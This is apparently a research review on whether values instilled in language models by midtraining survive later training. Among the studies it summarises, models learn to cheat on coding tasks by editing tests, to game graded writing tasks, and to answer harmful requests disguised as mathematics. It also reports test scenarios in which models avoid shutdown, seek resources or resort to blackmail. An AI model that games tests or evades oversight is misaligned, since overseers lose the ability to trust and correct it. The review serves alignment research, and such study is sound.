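The experiment is set in an invented world of sea trade, where the model is a dispatch clerk who assigns each voyage to one of the crews bidding for it. A clerk who follows the charter starts by ruling out any crew that lacks the skill or speciality for the voyage, or has already completed three voyages that week. The clerk then picks the remaining crew with the fewest voyages that year, using three further rules to break ties. A clerk who maximises profit picks the crew with the lowest quote. Since the charter's rules don't involve price, the team could set the quotes so that the two motivations led to the same crew or to different ones.

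The team had language models write memos, incident reports, blog posts and other documents about clerks who follow the charter, and a matching set about clerks who maximise profit. They midtrained three base models on these documents. Gemma-3-12B trained on 1 to 50 million tokens, Gemma-3-27B on 5 to 190 million, and GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters) on 20 million to 1 billion. These totals include repeats. The models saw each document four times, so 190 million tokens means about 47.5 million unique ones. Control models trained on ordinary text instead.

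Every model then had a short round of general assistant training, followed by two passes through 8,192 dispatch tasks, each with a one-line answer naming the chosen crew.

### What 164 examples changed

The fall from 90% to 13% was in GLM-4.5-Air trained on 190 million tokens of charter documents. The rate also fell in the GLM control, which was trained without them. When all 8,192 final examples fitted both motivations, the control followed the charter in 37% of test cases where the two conflicted. When 164 of the examples showed the clerk choosing the cheapest crew over the charter's choice, the control followed the charter in only 5% of those cases. The advantage from the charter documents therefore shrank from 53 percentage points to 8.

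Baines and colleagues give three sizes for this conflicting data: 45,000, 80,000 and 180,000 tokens. The 164 examples are each 300 to 1,200 tokens long, so they total at least 49,000 tokens, which rules out the lowest figure. The other two roughly agree if 80,000 counts one of the two passes through the data and 180,000 counts both. The model was trained to predict only the answers, which make up about 2% of each example, so the text that overrode 190 million tokens of documents was probably less than 2,000 tokens long.

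The table shows how often the models followed the charter when it conflicted with profit, after three versions of the final training.

| Model | Charter documents (tokens) | All examples ambiguous | 2% favour profit | 2% favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | None | 22% | 8% | 65% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 50 million | 65% | 9% | 88% |
| Gemma-3-27B | None | 43% | 10% | 85% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 190 million | 75% | 5% | 91% |
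| GLM-4.5-Air | None | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 190 million | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 1 billion | 89% | 17% | 94% |

More documents helped when the final examples were ambiguous. In Gemma-3-12B, charter choices rose from 18% to 65% as the documents increased from 1 million to 50 million tokens. Once 2% of the examples favoured profit, adding documents made almost no difference. GLM's charter choices rose only from 13% to 17% as the documents increased from 190 million to 1 billion tokens, which could be chance. Each figure comes from a single training run, and four Gemma-3-27B controls with the same final training ranged from 4% to 10%.

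The last column is perhaps worse for the argument that volume matters. A Gemma-3-27B model that had never read about the charter reached 85% with 164 examples of following it, while the same model reached 75% with 190 million tokens of charter documents and only ambiguous examples.

Conflicting examples also made the models more sensitive to price. After ambiguous training, the GLM model kept choosing the charter's crew even as the team raised that crew's price. After training with 2% profit-seeking examples, it chose that crew much less often as the price rose, so it followed the value mainly when the crew was cheap.

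In another run, 10% of the examples favoured the charter, 10% favoured profit and the rest fitted both. Training on this mix also removed most of the effect of midtraining, although the examples favoured neither side overall.

The reverse case is less clear. With profit documents and ambiguous examples, GLM chose the most profitable crew 92% of the time. Replacing 164 examples with charter-following ones cut this to 46%. The full results show that the model still chose profit slightly more often than the charter (38%), although Baines and colleagues describe the preference as reversed. A control with the same final training chose profit 9% of the time, so the profit documents still accounted for a 37-point difference.

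That looks like resistance to later training. One explanation is that the model had seen profit-seeking in pretraining but not the charter. But the Gemma controls also leaned towards profit after ambiguous training, and profit documents still gave the Gemma models almost no protection. The GLM result may be peculiar to one run.

### Rules that the final examples left out

A developer can't demonstrate every situation in which a value applies. Much of midtraining's appeal is that it might cover the rest. To test this, the team built the final examples so that only five of the charter's seven rules for choosing a crew decided the answer. The other two appeared only in the midtraining documents. Even when every final example followed the charter, GLM applied these two rules just 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a control. In Gemma-3-27B, the documents raised the figure from 26% to 37%.

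Part of that gain depended on documents that worked through a specific case. When the team replaced the worked cases for the two missing rules with the same number of tokens of general description, the gain shrank in both models. For Gemma-3-12B, they also removed the worked cases for every rule while keeping the amount of text the same. With ambiguous final examples, the model followed the charter 37% of the time, compared with 65% with the usual documents and 22% with none. The documents' content therefore accounted for more than half of their effect. Neither version offered any protection once 2% of the final examples favoured profit.

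Reinforcement learning weakened the effect of midtraining even without conflicting examples. The team added the weight changes from midtraining to Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a public model already trained as an assistant. After supervised training on ambiguous examples, the charter model followed the charter more often than the control did, by 34 points in the team's main account and 20 in their full results. After reinforcement learning on ambiguous tasks without step-by-step reasoning, the lead was 8 points and both models usually chose profit.

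With reasoning switched on, the charter model often recalled the charter, sometimes word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The team could not tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. Alternatively, reinforcement learning may have favoured comparing prices over working through seven rules because it was simpler and earned the same reward.

### How far the result generalises

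Although the conflicting examples made up only 2% of the data, they were the only ones that could distinguish the two motivations, and they all favoured profit. The other 98% fitted both motivations, so training on them did not favour the charter over profit.

Those examples also used the same task and answer format as the test. The model may have learned a rule as narrow as "in dispatch tasks, pick the cheapest crew", and its answers to questions about rules and profit elsewhere barely changed. So if a developer's later data include a few examples that violate the value in one task, the model might lose the value in that task and keep it in others.

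Another experiment by the same team partly answers both objections, because the rest of the fine-tuning data supported the value and the test differed from the training. The team repeated earlier work by Chloe Li and others, who had midtrained models on documents about a specification of good behaviour and then fine-tuned them on about 10,000 questions with answers that followed it. The test was a set of dilemmas in which the model acts as an autonomous agent and can do serious harm.

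When no answers went against the specification, Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved 6% of the time with training on the documents and 44% without it. When 2% of the answers went against the specification, the rates rose to 31% and 65%. The model trained on the documents still misbehaved far less often, although its rate rose slightly more (25 points against 21). When 20% of the answers were contrary, it misbehaved as often as the original model, at 67%. Qwen3-32B did not return to its original rate until 80% were contrary. These results don't support a general rule that 2% is enough to undo a value.

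A second reply is that the charter was fictional and the models knew it only from synthetic documents. A value such as honesty, which pretraining text already supports, might be harder to displace than an arbitrary rule about which crew has deferred the most voyages. But pretraining text also contains plenty of lying, so later training on examples of lying would also build on what the model had already learned.

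The assistant training was also deliberately short. It used about 100 million tokens, a tenth of Olmo 3's post-training, and included no preference training or reinforcement learning. A commercial developer would normally use those stages to reinforce the value before anyone fine-tuned the model on a particular task. Baines and colleagues acknowledge that the public methods they copied are probably worse than those of leading developers. But a value also has more chances to fade during a longer pipeline, so it is unclear which way a full one would have moved the result.

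### Rewarding a model for breaking its rules

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, gave a model much more thorough value training before trying to undo it. They started from gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, and wrote a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six listed cheeses to six others. The original model did not have the last two preferences, so including them made it easy to see what the training had added.

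The model first trained on 25 million tokens of documents about the constitution, then on about 5,000 questions and answers, two fifths of them about situations the rules cover. Finally, it went through 60 steps of reinforcement learning in which another model scored its answers against the constitution. After this, it nearly always chose the listed cheese and the American company.

The team then ran two kinds of reinforcement learning that rewarded breaking a rule. In one, the model earned reward for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems, but lost reward for answering them in their plain form. After 60 steps, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests in the mathematical form, up from 8%. The models trained on the constitution reached 60% after 60 steps, and by 120 steps their rate was almost as high as the original's. Rewarding them for following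 the constitution on other prompts in the same run slowed the change, but they still reached 65%.

Even the delay had little to do with the rule against harm, because a model trained on a constitution without that rule was slowed about as much. The later training had not erased the rule from the models either. Their reasoning before 92% of their harmful answers included an argument that the rules did not apply, such as that a shiv is "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the original model after the same training.

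The other kind of reinforcement learning used coding tasks that a model could pass by cheating, for instance by editing the tests. The team measured cheating on new tasks with contradictory tests, which no honest solution can pass. On one set, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The rate rose to 52% for models trained on a version of the constitution that simply assigned the rules to the model, and to 13% for models trained on a version that derived the rules from loyalty to America. Repeated runs varied so much that Khursheed and colleagues do not treat the gap between 52% and 13% as a large difference.

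The models kept some of what they had learned, mostly in situations unlike the ones that earned reward. After the coding runs, they still gamed written tasks about half as often as the original model. One such task was a thank-you note scored by its number of grateful phrases. After the harmful-request runs, the original model lied more often on factual questions, while their rate of lying barely rose. Their preference for the listed cheeses mostly survived both sets of runs. But the damage from the harmful-request runs extended beyond one style of request, and every model also took harmful actions more often in dilemmas where it acted as an agent.

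Mixing value data into the later training had a similarly uneven effect. In some coding runs, the team devoted about a quarter of the tokens to questions about the constitution. Gaming on the written tasks fell to about 25%, compared with 37% in runs that mixed in ordinary chat, but cheating on code did not fall. The constitution questions were single conversational exchanges, and they protected behaviour in a similar format, as we would expect if rehearsal protects only the kinds of behaviour its examples cover.

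This evidence strengthens the view that later training decides, because it involves several stages of value training and values closer to those that developers want. It also narrows the view, since the losses were largest in the behaviour that earned reward. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's constitution training lasted through reinforcement learning because the reinforcement learning did not reward the opposite behaviour. They tested only one 20-billion-parameter model and did not vary the amount of value data, so more data might have slowed the losses further. Their opposing training was also extreme, because half of the prompts in the harmful-request runs carried the mathematical trigger and every task in the coding runs was open to cheating.

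### When harmless data conflict with a value

The view depends on knowing which later data oppose a value, and this can be hard to tell. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on examples that were acceptable in their own setting. One dataset of about 1,000 examples covered choosing animals by sex in farming and breeding. Another covered keeping or sharing research data and open-source code. The team used a language model to remove answers that seemed misaligned, usually less than 1% of the total.

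They then asked the models about situations where the same behaviour would be wrong. After training on the breeding data, the share of misaligned answers to questions about equality between men and women rose from 0.6–3.4%, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1%. After training on the research data, the share for questions about people's private data rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. A third dataset, which included factual descriptions of animals jumping from cliffs and soldiers in combat, made answers about physical safety worse, though by less in the Llama models, which had started with more misaligned answers.

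These figures probably overstate the usual danger. A language model wrote each test question to match a training example, often with similar wording, and another model made the questions more challenging. Rewording the questions reduced the effect but did not remove it. A more natural test used 391 examples from Dolly, a public instruction dataset. In these examples, the user asks the model to choose between options such as types of vehicle. Models trained on them gave more unfair answers about groups of people than models trained on 391 random Dolly examples.

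The likely cause is the overlap that continual learning theory describes. Questions about which calves to keep and which applicants to hire produce similar activity patterns in the model, so training on the first also changes its response to the second. When Bakman and colleagues made the model's internal representations of the training questions less like those of the test questions during fine-tuning, misalignment fell in most cases.

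This makes it hard to tell unrelated data from conflicting data. Examples about cattle breeding seem unrelated to equality at work, but whether they conflict with that value depends on how the model generalises from them, which a developer cannot see by checking the examples one at a time. A livestock company could fine-tune a model on proper data and weaken a value that the data never mention.

The damage was also narrow. Training on one dataset usually had little effect on the other two subjects, and scores on general alignment tests hardly changed, so those tests could miss the problem. Adding general safety data did not reliably prevent it, even with four safety examples for every research example. Adding just 50 good answers about private data did return misalignment on that subject to about its original rate, but it is hard to know in advance which examples to write.

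### What this implies for unrelated training

The dispatch experiment does not show that 164 coding exercises would erase a value. The 90% result is also not good evidence that a value survives unrelated training, because the 8,192 ambiguous examples all showed a clerk making the choice that the charter required. They were closer to practice in following the charter than to unrelated data.

Khursheed and colleagues' control runs come closer to testing this. They trained two of the constitution models on ordinary bug-fixing tasks, with the tests protected against editing. The models did not become more likely to take harmful actions as agents, but their preference for America, which had been almost total, fell to 59.5% in one model and 77% in the other. In a separate set of control runs on harmless prompts, the America preference ended between 18.8% and 89%, while the cheese preference stayed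 at 90% or above. The same later training can therefore erode one instilled preference and leave another largely intact. The cheese rule may have been more durable because it was a fixed list, or because assistants are less inclined to stay neutral about cheese than about countries.

Baines and colleagues also found losses without any contrary data, though with programming rules rather than values. They midtrained models on documents about "Python 4", an invented version of Python, and then fine-tuned them on correct solutions that used four of its unusual rules but never needed four others. The models then used the four missing rules less often. After 1,024 examples, a Gemma-4-12B model midtrained on 22 million tokens used them 9% of the time on questions designed to require them, down from 48%.

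In this case, more midtraining seems to have helped. GLM-4.5-Air's use of the missing rules fell from 75% to 50% when it had trained on 200 million tokens about Python 4, and from 41% to 11% when it had trained on 40 million. The model with more data kept about two thirds of what it had learned, and the other kept about a quarter. Both had seen each document four times, so the larger total came from more unique text, not more repetition. There was only one run of each, but the fivefold increase in documents made a large difference here, where the later examples only left the rules out, and little difference in the dispatch results, where the examples favoured profit.

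## Whether instilled values survive unrelated training

Baines and colleagues' Python 4 models forgot less when trained on more documents, but they had learned programming rules rather than values. Three research teams have run comparable tests on values, with conflicting results. In one test, the value kept most of its effect through billions of tokens of further training. In another, training on a few thousand everyday questions and answers removed much of the effect. In the third, the value lasted through reinforcement learning, although that training rewarded similar behaviour.

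### Documents about well-behaved AI

Tice and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained them on 50 billion tokens. For one model, they added about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents (roughly 1% of the total). These documents describe an AI system that faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well, and explain why it rejected the alternative.

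The test consists of 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. The misaligned action typically helps the AI avoid shutdown, gain resources or protect its own goals. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 of these scenarios, with about 2,800 documents for each. The model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on those scenarios, compared with 45% for a model trained without the documents. On the other 1,503 scenarios, which the documents did not cover, the figures were 6% and 40%, so the model had not simply memorised answers.

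All the models then had the same assistant training, with about 4 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning and 270,000 preference pairs. The table shows how often they chose the misaligned action on the 2,671 scenarios. It includes two models that received only 500 million tokens of the documents, late in training. The last column shows the results with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that describes the model as helpful, honest and harmless.

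| Documents about well-behaved AI | Before assistant training | After, no system prompt | After, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| 5.5 billion tokens, throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| 500 million tokens, during midtraining | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| 500 million tokens, after midtraining | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

The advantage of the model that saw the documents throughout fell from 36 points to 22 without a system prompt, and to 24 with one. However, assistant training was somewhat related to the value. It included more than 100,000 safety examples and lowered the rate even for the model that had never seen the documents. Tice and colleagues point out that these examples mostly concern misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than AI systems that deceive people or seek power. They suggest this mismatch explains why the model that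 saw the documents got slightly worse.

Adding the documents only in the last tenth of training, called midtraining, gave about four fifths of the improvement with the system prompt and about half without it. Adding 500 million tokens after midtraining worked better still. That model finished within about two points of the one trained on eleven times as many tokens, which is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that more data gives more protection.

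But the models that received the documents late also lost more of what they had gained. They had the lowest rates of misaligned choices before assistant training, but without a system prompt those rates then rose by 14 and 18 points, compared with 4 points for the model that saw the documents throughout. The music experiments also found that early exposure made an ability last longer. In this comparison, though, the model with early exposure had also trained on far more documents, so either timing or volume could explain the difference. A rate as low as 0.9% also has little room to fall further.

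The content of the documents mattered at least as much as their volume. In a related experiment, Tice and colleagues used 881 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include a kind AI character, such as a steadfast AI companion in *Huckleberry Finn*. These stories reduced misaligned choices far less than the documents about high-stakes decisions, which more closely resembled the test.

After assistant training, the team fine-tuned the models on another 728 million tokens of Python exercises and multiple-choice questions. Each model's rate of misaligned choices stayed close to its level after assistant training. The models did not show the drift back towards their behaviour at the end of pretraining that elasticity would predict.

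This was a mild test, though, because the models had already seen the multiple-choice questions in midtraining and again in supervised fine-tuning, and their assistant training had included plenty of Python. More training on familiar material should change a model's weights very little. The model without the documents also kept the improvement it had made during assistant training. Since values from both stages survived, the result does not show that a value learned in pretraining is more durable than one learned later.

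The documents did not reliably protect the models against harmful examples. When the team fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous recommendations about extreme sports, all of them became broadly misaligned, including the one that had behaved best beforehand.

### Compassion for animals

Concern for animals is a useful value to study here because ordinary assistant training seldom reinforces it. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) took copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant, and trained each on one of two datasets. One contained about 2,500 synthetic documents, such as policy memos, research abstracts and news articles, that presented concern for animals as a normal part of competent decision-making. The other contained a similar number of conversations in which a user asks about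 an animal and the assistant gives a compassionate answer.

The test has 26 questions. In one, a farmer with 1,200 acres of corn asks for help planning how to spray a long-lasting pesticide. Another language model then marks the answer pass or fail on several criteria, such as whether it identifies large-scale harm to animals without being prompted and whether it suggests less harmful options.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh then fine-tuned both models on everyday instructions from Alpaca. This later training was gentler than the value training, with a quarter of the learning rate and half as many added weights.

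| Value training | Before later training | After 2,500 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 76.8% | 47.9% | 52.2% |
| Conversations | 40.4% | 41.7% | 51.7% |

Training on documents initially had a much larger effect than training on conversations, but fine-tuning on the first 2,500 everyday examples lowered the document model's score by 29 points. After 5,000 examples, the difference between the two models was small enough to be easily explained by chance. Brazilek and Tidmarsh conclude that training on documents is more robust to later fine-tuning than training on conversations. The figures hardly support this, since the document model lost its 36-point lead while the conversation model's score never fell.

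The conversation model's 11-point gain is odd because the data had no particular connection to animals. The test probably also rewards general skill at answering questions. In a separate experiment, ordinary instruction training raised a base model's score from 10.2% to between 17% and 20%. The document model may therefore have lost more compassion than its score of 52.2% suggests, with improved general skill making up some of the difference. Or both models could have kept much of their compassion. To find out, the team would need to fine-tune a model with no animal training on the same 5,000 examples.

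The documents and conversations also differed in volume and variety, so the document model's initial advantage might have had little to do with format. The document model trained on 5.12 million tokens about compassion, 27 times as many as the conversation model's 0.19 million. The conversation total was so low because the training counted only the assistant's replies, which averaged 74 tokens. The documents were also more repetitive. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, the average similarity between two documents was 0.48, compared with 0.21 for two conversations.

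Kutasov and colleagues compared the formats more cleanly by turning documents about Claude's constitution into conversations with the same content. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution more accurately, but they had only a slight advantage on open-ended questions about their values.

One effect of the animal documents did survive later instruction training. Although the documents dealt only with animals, they also made models more compassionate towards people than a control model trained on documents about urban density. The test of this had only 15 questions, but it suggests that a single measure can miss some of what remains.

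### Is helpfulness data unrelated?

*Helpfulness Hurts* tested whether the subject of the later training matters. It started with a Llama 3.1 8B model that had been trained on 3,000 documents about compassion for animals and scored 60.2% on 30 English questions from a newer version of the same test. One copy was then trained on 5,000 general instructions and answers from Dolly, and its score fell to 35.7%. Another copy was trained on 5,000 programming exercises and scored 65.2%, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

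The difference also appeared in other languages, although all the later training data was in English. On 84 questions in languages such as Arabic, Hebrew and Vietnamese, the original model scored 38.6%, the Dolly model 22.9% and the coding model 48.6%.

Training on code lowered the score more when the later stage was reinforcement learning. After 1,500 examples, the score was 15.4% with general prompts and 30.3% with coding prompts, so even the coding model had lost half of its original score. The two runs used different reward models, which may explain some of the gap. The 15.4% result also conflicts with an earlier finding from the same research group. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that reinforcement learning for general helpfulness did not reduce compassion, apparently with the same reward model as the general-prompt run here.

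The evidence is weaker still for moral reasoning in general. On the same 67 English questions in a broader test, the coding model beat the Dolly model by 25.5 points in one run but only 2.8 points in another.

It is debatable whether Dolly counts as unrelated data. It was not written to teach anything about animals, and most of its examples have nothing to do with them. But if a user asks how to get rid of mice and the dataset's answer lists only traps and poisons, the example teaches the model to leave out the humane option that the animal test expects a compassionate model to mention. A general dataset could contain many such examples, while programming exercises would contain almost none.

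One pair of answers in *Helpfulness Hurts* illustrates the change. In the prompt, a farmer whose land is overrun by wild horses is considering a cull. The Dolly model only recommends culling and fencing and gives a price per head. The coding model also calls culling probably the quickest solution, but it raises the ethical difficulties and suggests fertility control and rehoming.

However, the Dolly model may simply have learned to write shorter and less careful answers. Shorter answers have less room for the considerations that earn points. The test's control questions check that a model does not show concern for things that plainly cannot suffer. A model that had lost only its compassion should score higher on these, but the Dolly model's score fell from 56% to 22%, while the coding model's rose to 78%. Some of the Dolly model's drop on the main test may therefore reflect a loss of general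 ability. The Dolly dataset is known for errors and uneven answers, so a better helpfulness dataset might do less harm.

Ordinary instruction data can shift a model's values. Bhatia and colleagues studied two popular datasets, neither built to teach opinions about immigration. Among examples related to topics such as immigration, 67% in Alpaca took a supportive stance, while 72% in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, were neutral. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 points, and that probability reached roughly its peak within the first tenth of the run. Training the same model on Alpaca instead raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points.

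Training data can therefore be more or less related to the instilled values. A developer could measure how much of the drop comes from direct conflict with those values by removing every Dolly example about animals, food or pests and repeating the experiment. If the score still fell to about 36%, something else would have to cause most of the drop. Training on a third subject, such as mathematics, would show whether code is unusually safe or general helpfulness data is unusually harmful.

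### Documents about Claude's constitution

Kutasov and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that more value data helps. They trained models on different amounts of text about Claude's constitution, fine-tuned them all on the same small set of general chat data, and then tested them on the dilemma in which the model can resort to blackmail. The blackmail rate kept falling as the amount of constitution text increased, up to the largest dataset of 350 million tokens.

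One varied collection of more than 300 million tokens reduced the rate from over 60% to 25%. A large dataset with more emphasis on fictional stories about admirable AI characters reduced it from 65% to 19%. The stories did not mention blackmail, and many described ordinary but difficult conversations with users. Tice and colleagues, by contrast, had poor results with fiction. They suspected their 6.9-billion-parameter models could not generalise from everyday stories to high-stakes choices, which may be less of a problem for a Claude model.

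The smaller datasets were not random samples of the larger ones, so part of the trend could come from differences in content, though the team doubt that this matters much. A bigger limitation is that the experiment measured each model's blackmail rate only after chat training, so it cannot show whether more documents gave the model a stronger value to start with or helped it keep more of the value during that training.

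The team tested whether the benefits of training on the constitution documents last, using four versions of a smaller Claude model. The first had only general supervised training, mostly on harmless tasks such as mathematics and coding. The team trained the other three on the documents first, then trained one on the same general data, one on examples of harmless behaviour, and one on conversations about the model's values. All four then went through the reinforcement learning for harmlessness described earlier, and the benefits of the documents lasted.

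The version without the documents also improved during this stage but did not catch up, so the documents contributed something that reinforcement learning did not replace. But because the rewards favoured the value, the experiment does not show how long the value would last if the model were rewarded only for working code. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in an environment that rewards cheating.

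### Which stages move values

Research on the order of training stages gives indirect evidence about how durable values are, because it can show whether a value set during supervised fine-tuning survives later stages.

Bhatia and colleagues found roughly this pattern with standard preference data. In one set of runs, they used three preference-training methods on the same data. The probability of a supportive answer rose by 5 to 11 points for abortion and by 2 to 18 points for immigration. For action on climate change, it rose by only 1 point with direct preference optimisation, but by 20 and 27 points with the other two methods. They describe these changes as minimal, which seems to understate the largest.

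The researchers then wrote preference pairs in which the two answers took opposite sides of an issue. Training on these pairs with direct preference optimisation raised support for immigration by 53 points when the preferred answers matched the model's existing leaning. When the preferred answers went against that leaning, the model moved only part of the way. Proximal policy optimisation, a common form of reinforcement learning, barely changed the model's stance in either direction. This method penalises the model for moving far from its starting point, and the changes grew when the researchers weakened the penalty. A value might therefore survive reinforcement learning because the developer set a strong penalty, regardless of the earlier value data.

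Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports a similar pattern in much larger models. The company's interpretability team applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. They compared these models with the released versions, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The results were very close on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look dangerous, and a coding task that gave the model a chance to cheat.

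That is an encouraging sign that instilled values can last, because a leading model goes through extensive later training. But we can't tell from the comparison what the later stages contained. If some of the rewards favoured safe behaviour and others eroded it, the effects could have cancelled out. Google DeepMind also warns that the pattern may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

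Preference training had a larger effect on Olmo 3. In its 7-billion-parameter model, the relative priority of 265 values changed most during supervised fine-tuning for chat and during preference training. Supervised fine-tuning made the model more cautious about harmful requests, and preference training made it less cautious again. Much of the change came from a general shift in how readily the model refused, so it does not mean that hundreds of values changed independently.

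Reinforcement learning changed Olmo's values least. It rewarded only answers that could be checked, and included no further preference training. The type of reward may help explain why coding was so damaging in the reinforcement learning runs in *Helpfulness Hurts*. Those runs scored code with a reward model trained on preferences, which could have favoured a particular style of answer as well as correct code. An experiment could test this by using the same exercises but rewarding code only if it passes its tests.

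### Why the results differ

The table compares the main experiments. For Alpaca, the number of later tokens assumes about 100 per example. Dashes mark unknown figures.

| Experiment | Value tokens | Later tokens | Ratio | Starting model | Weights trained | Later data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues, assistant training | 5.5 billion | About 4 billion, plus preference pairs | About 1.4 to 1 | New 6.9-billion-parameter model | All | Mixed conversations, some about safety | Lead fell from 36 to 22 points |
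| Tice and colleagues, further training | 5.5 billion | 728 million | About 7.5 to 1 | Same model after assistant training | All | Python and multiple-choice questions | Little change |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh, documents | 5.12 million | About 0.5 million | About 10 to 1 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | LoRA | Everyday instructions | Score fell from 76.8% to 52.2% |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh, conversations | 0.19 million | About 0.5 million | About 0.4 to 1 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | LoRA | Everyday instructions | Score rose from 40.4% to 51.7% |
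| *Helpfulness Hurts*, general data | About 3 million | 5,000 examples | – | Llama 3.1 8B | LoRA | General instructions | Score fell from 60.2% to 35.7% |
| *Helpfulness Hurts*, code | About 3 million | 5,000 examples | – | Llama 3.1 8B | LoRA | Programming exercises | No clear change (60.2% to 65.2%) |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Up to 350 million in related runs | – | – | Smaller Claude model | – | Reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Benefit persisted |
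| Bhatia and colleagues | – | – | – | Llama 3 and Qwen 3 | All | Standard preference pairs | Stances mostly held, with exceptions |

The ratio of value tokens to later tokens does not explain the disagreement. The model trained on the animal documents had about ten value tokens for every later token, the highest ratio in the table, and still lost 25 points. In Tice and colleagues' assistant training, there was almost as much later data as value data, yet about 60% of the lead remained.

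The absolute amount of value data remains a possible explanation. Tice and colleagues used about a thousand times as many value tokens as Brazilek and Tidmarsh, and even their late-exposure models had about a hundred times as many. A few million tokens might produce only a shallow change, while hundreds of millions might change more of the network. The Python 4 result is consistent with this. But none of the studies in the table varied the amount of value data and measured the value before and after the same unrelated training.

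Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training explains the difference in results, because they trained a finished assistant while Tice and colleagues started from scratch. But in one of their own experiments, they trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 5,400 animal documents before any assistant training, and ordinary supervised fine-tuning still greatly reduced its compassion score. This counts against their explanation, since starting with a base model is evidently not enough to protect a value.

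The animal studies also used LoRA for the value training, while Tice and colleagues trained the whole network, and nobody has tested the effect of this difference. A value instilled through LoRA's limited changes might be easier to overwrite. But the later training in the animal studies used LoRA too, which limits how much it could overwrite, so switching to full training could make the loss of the value smaller or larger.

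The subject of the later data is the explanation with the strongest experimental support, because *Helpfulness Hurts* varied the subject while keeping the starting model and the number of examples the same. It could explain why 728 million tokens of Python and multiple-choice questions did less damage than a few thousand everyday instructions. It fits the first row of the table less well, because that assistant training included about 300,000 WildChat conversations. The safety examples in the same mixture may have offset some of the damage, and repeating the training without them would show how much they offset.

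A subject far from the value is no guarantee either, since training on chemistry weakened the values of all Minder and colleagues' models.

Differences between the tests may explain some of the disagreement. Tice and colleagues asked models to pick one of two actions, and their models had practised multiple-choice questions in several stages of training. The animal studies graded written answers for the considerations they included. A model that picked up a habit of brief, practical replies would lose points on the written test but not on the multiple-choice one, even if its priorities had not changed. Researchers could check this with little extra work by giving both kinds of test to the same models.

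To test whether more documents make a value last longer, a developer could train all the weights of one base model on 5, 50 or 500 million tokens of documents about animals, drawing the smaller sets at random from the largest. The developer would then train one copy of each model on Alpaca and another on code, and do the same with a model that had seen no animal data. If the models trained on more documents kept a larger share of their advantage over that model after Alpaca, volume would explain much of what Tice and colleagues found. If they all lost the same share, more documents could still make a value stronger at the start but would not slow its decline.

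## Rehearsal and weight consolidation tested on safety-trained models

If a developer cannot count on earlier value data to last, they can try to protect the value during later training, either by rehearsing some of that data or by limiting how far the model changes. No study has directly compared this with spending the same effort on more value data beforehand. Alssum and colleagues tested rehearsal on refusals. They trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples and then on 5,000 GSM8K mathematics problems, after which it gave harmful answers to 66% of harmful requests. When they rehearsed 250 safety examples during the mathematics training, the figure was 0.5%.

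### Six methods compared

Half of the 10,000 examples were harmful requests with detailed refusals, and the other half were harmless requests that looked dangerous. The later tasks were mathematics, judging whether film reviews are positive, and writing Python.

Three of the methods store safety examples. Dark experience replay (DER) also stores the safety-trained model's output scores for each example, and penalises the model for departing from those scores. Refresh learning trains on the stored refusals, with a small unlearning step before each update. A-GEM uses the examples only to correct training steps that would harm safety.

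The other three methods don't use stored examples during later training. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to important weights. Learning without forgetting penalises changes in the model's final internal state as it processes the new task's data. MagMax fine-tunes the model as usual, then merges the versions from before and after, taking each weight from whichever version has it further from its original value.

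The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered, followed by its score on the task.

| Method | Mathematics: harmful / score | Film reviews: harmful / score | Code: harmful / score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
| Refresh learning | 0.2 / 22.0 | 0.2 / 87.3 | 0.0 / 20.1 |
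| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| MagMax | 16.0 / 22.8 | 2.2 / 90.4 | 9.3 / 14.6 |

Rehearsing stored examples worked best, though it slightly lowered most task scores. Weight consolidation left the model unsafe after fine-tuning on mathematics and cut its coding score by more than half. This may be partly due to the flaw Wiest identified in how the method estimates which weights matter.

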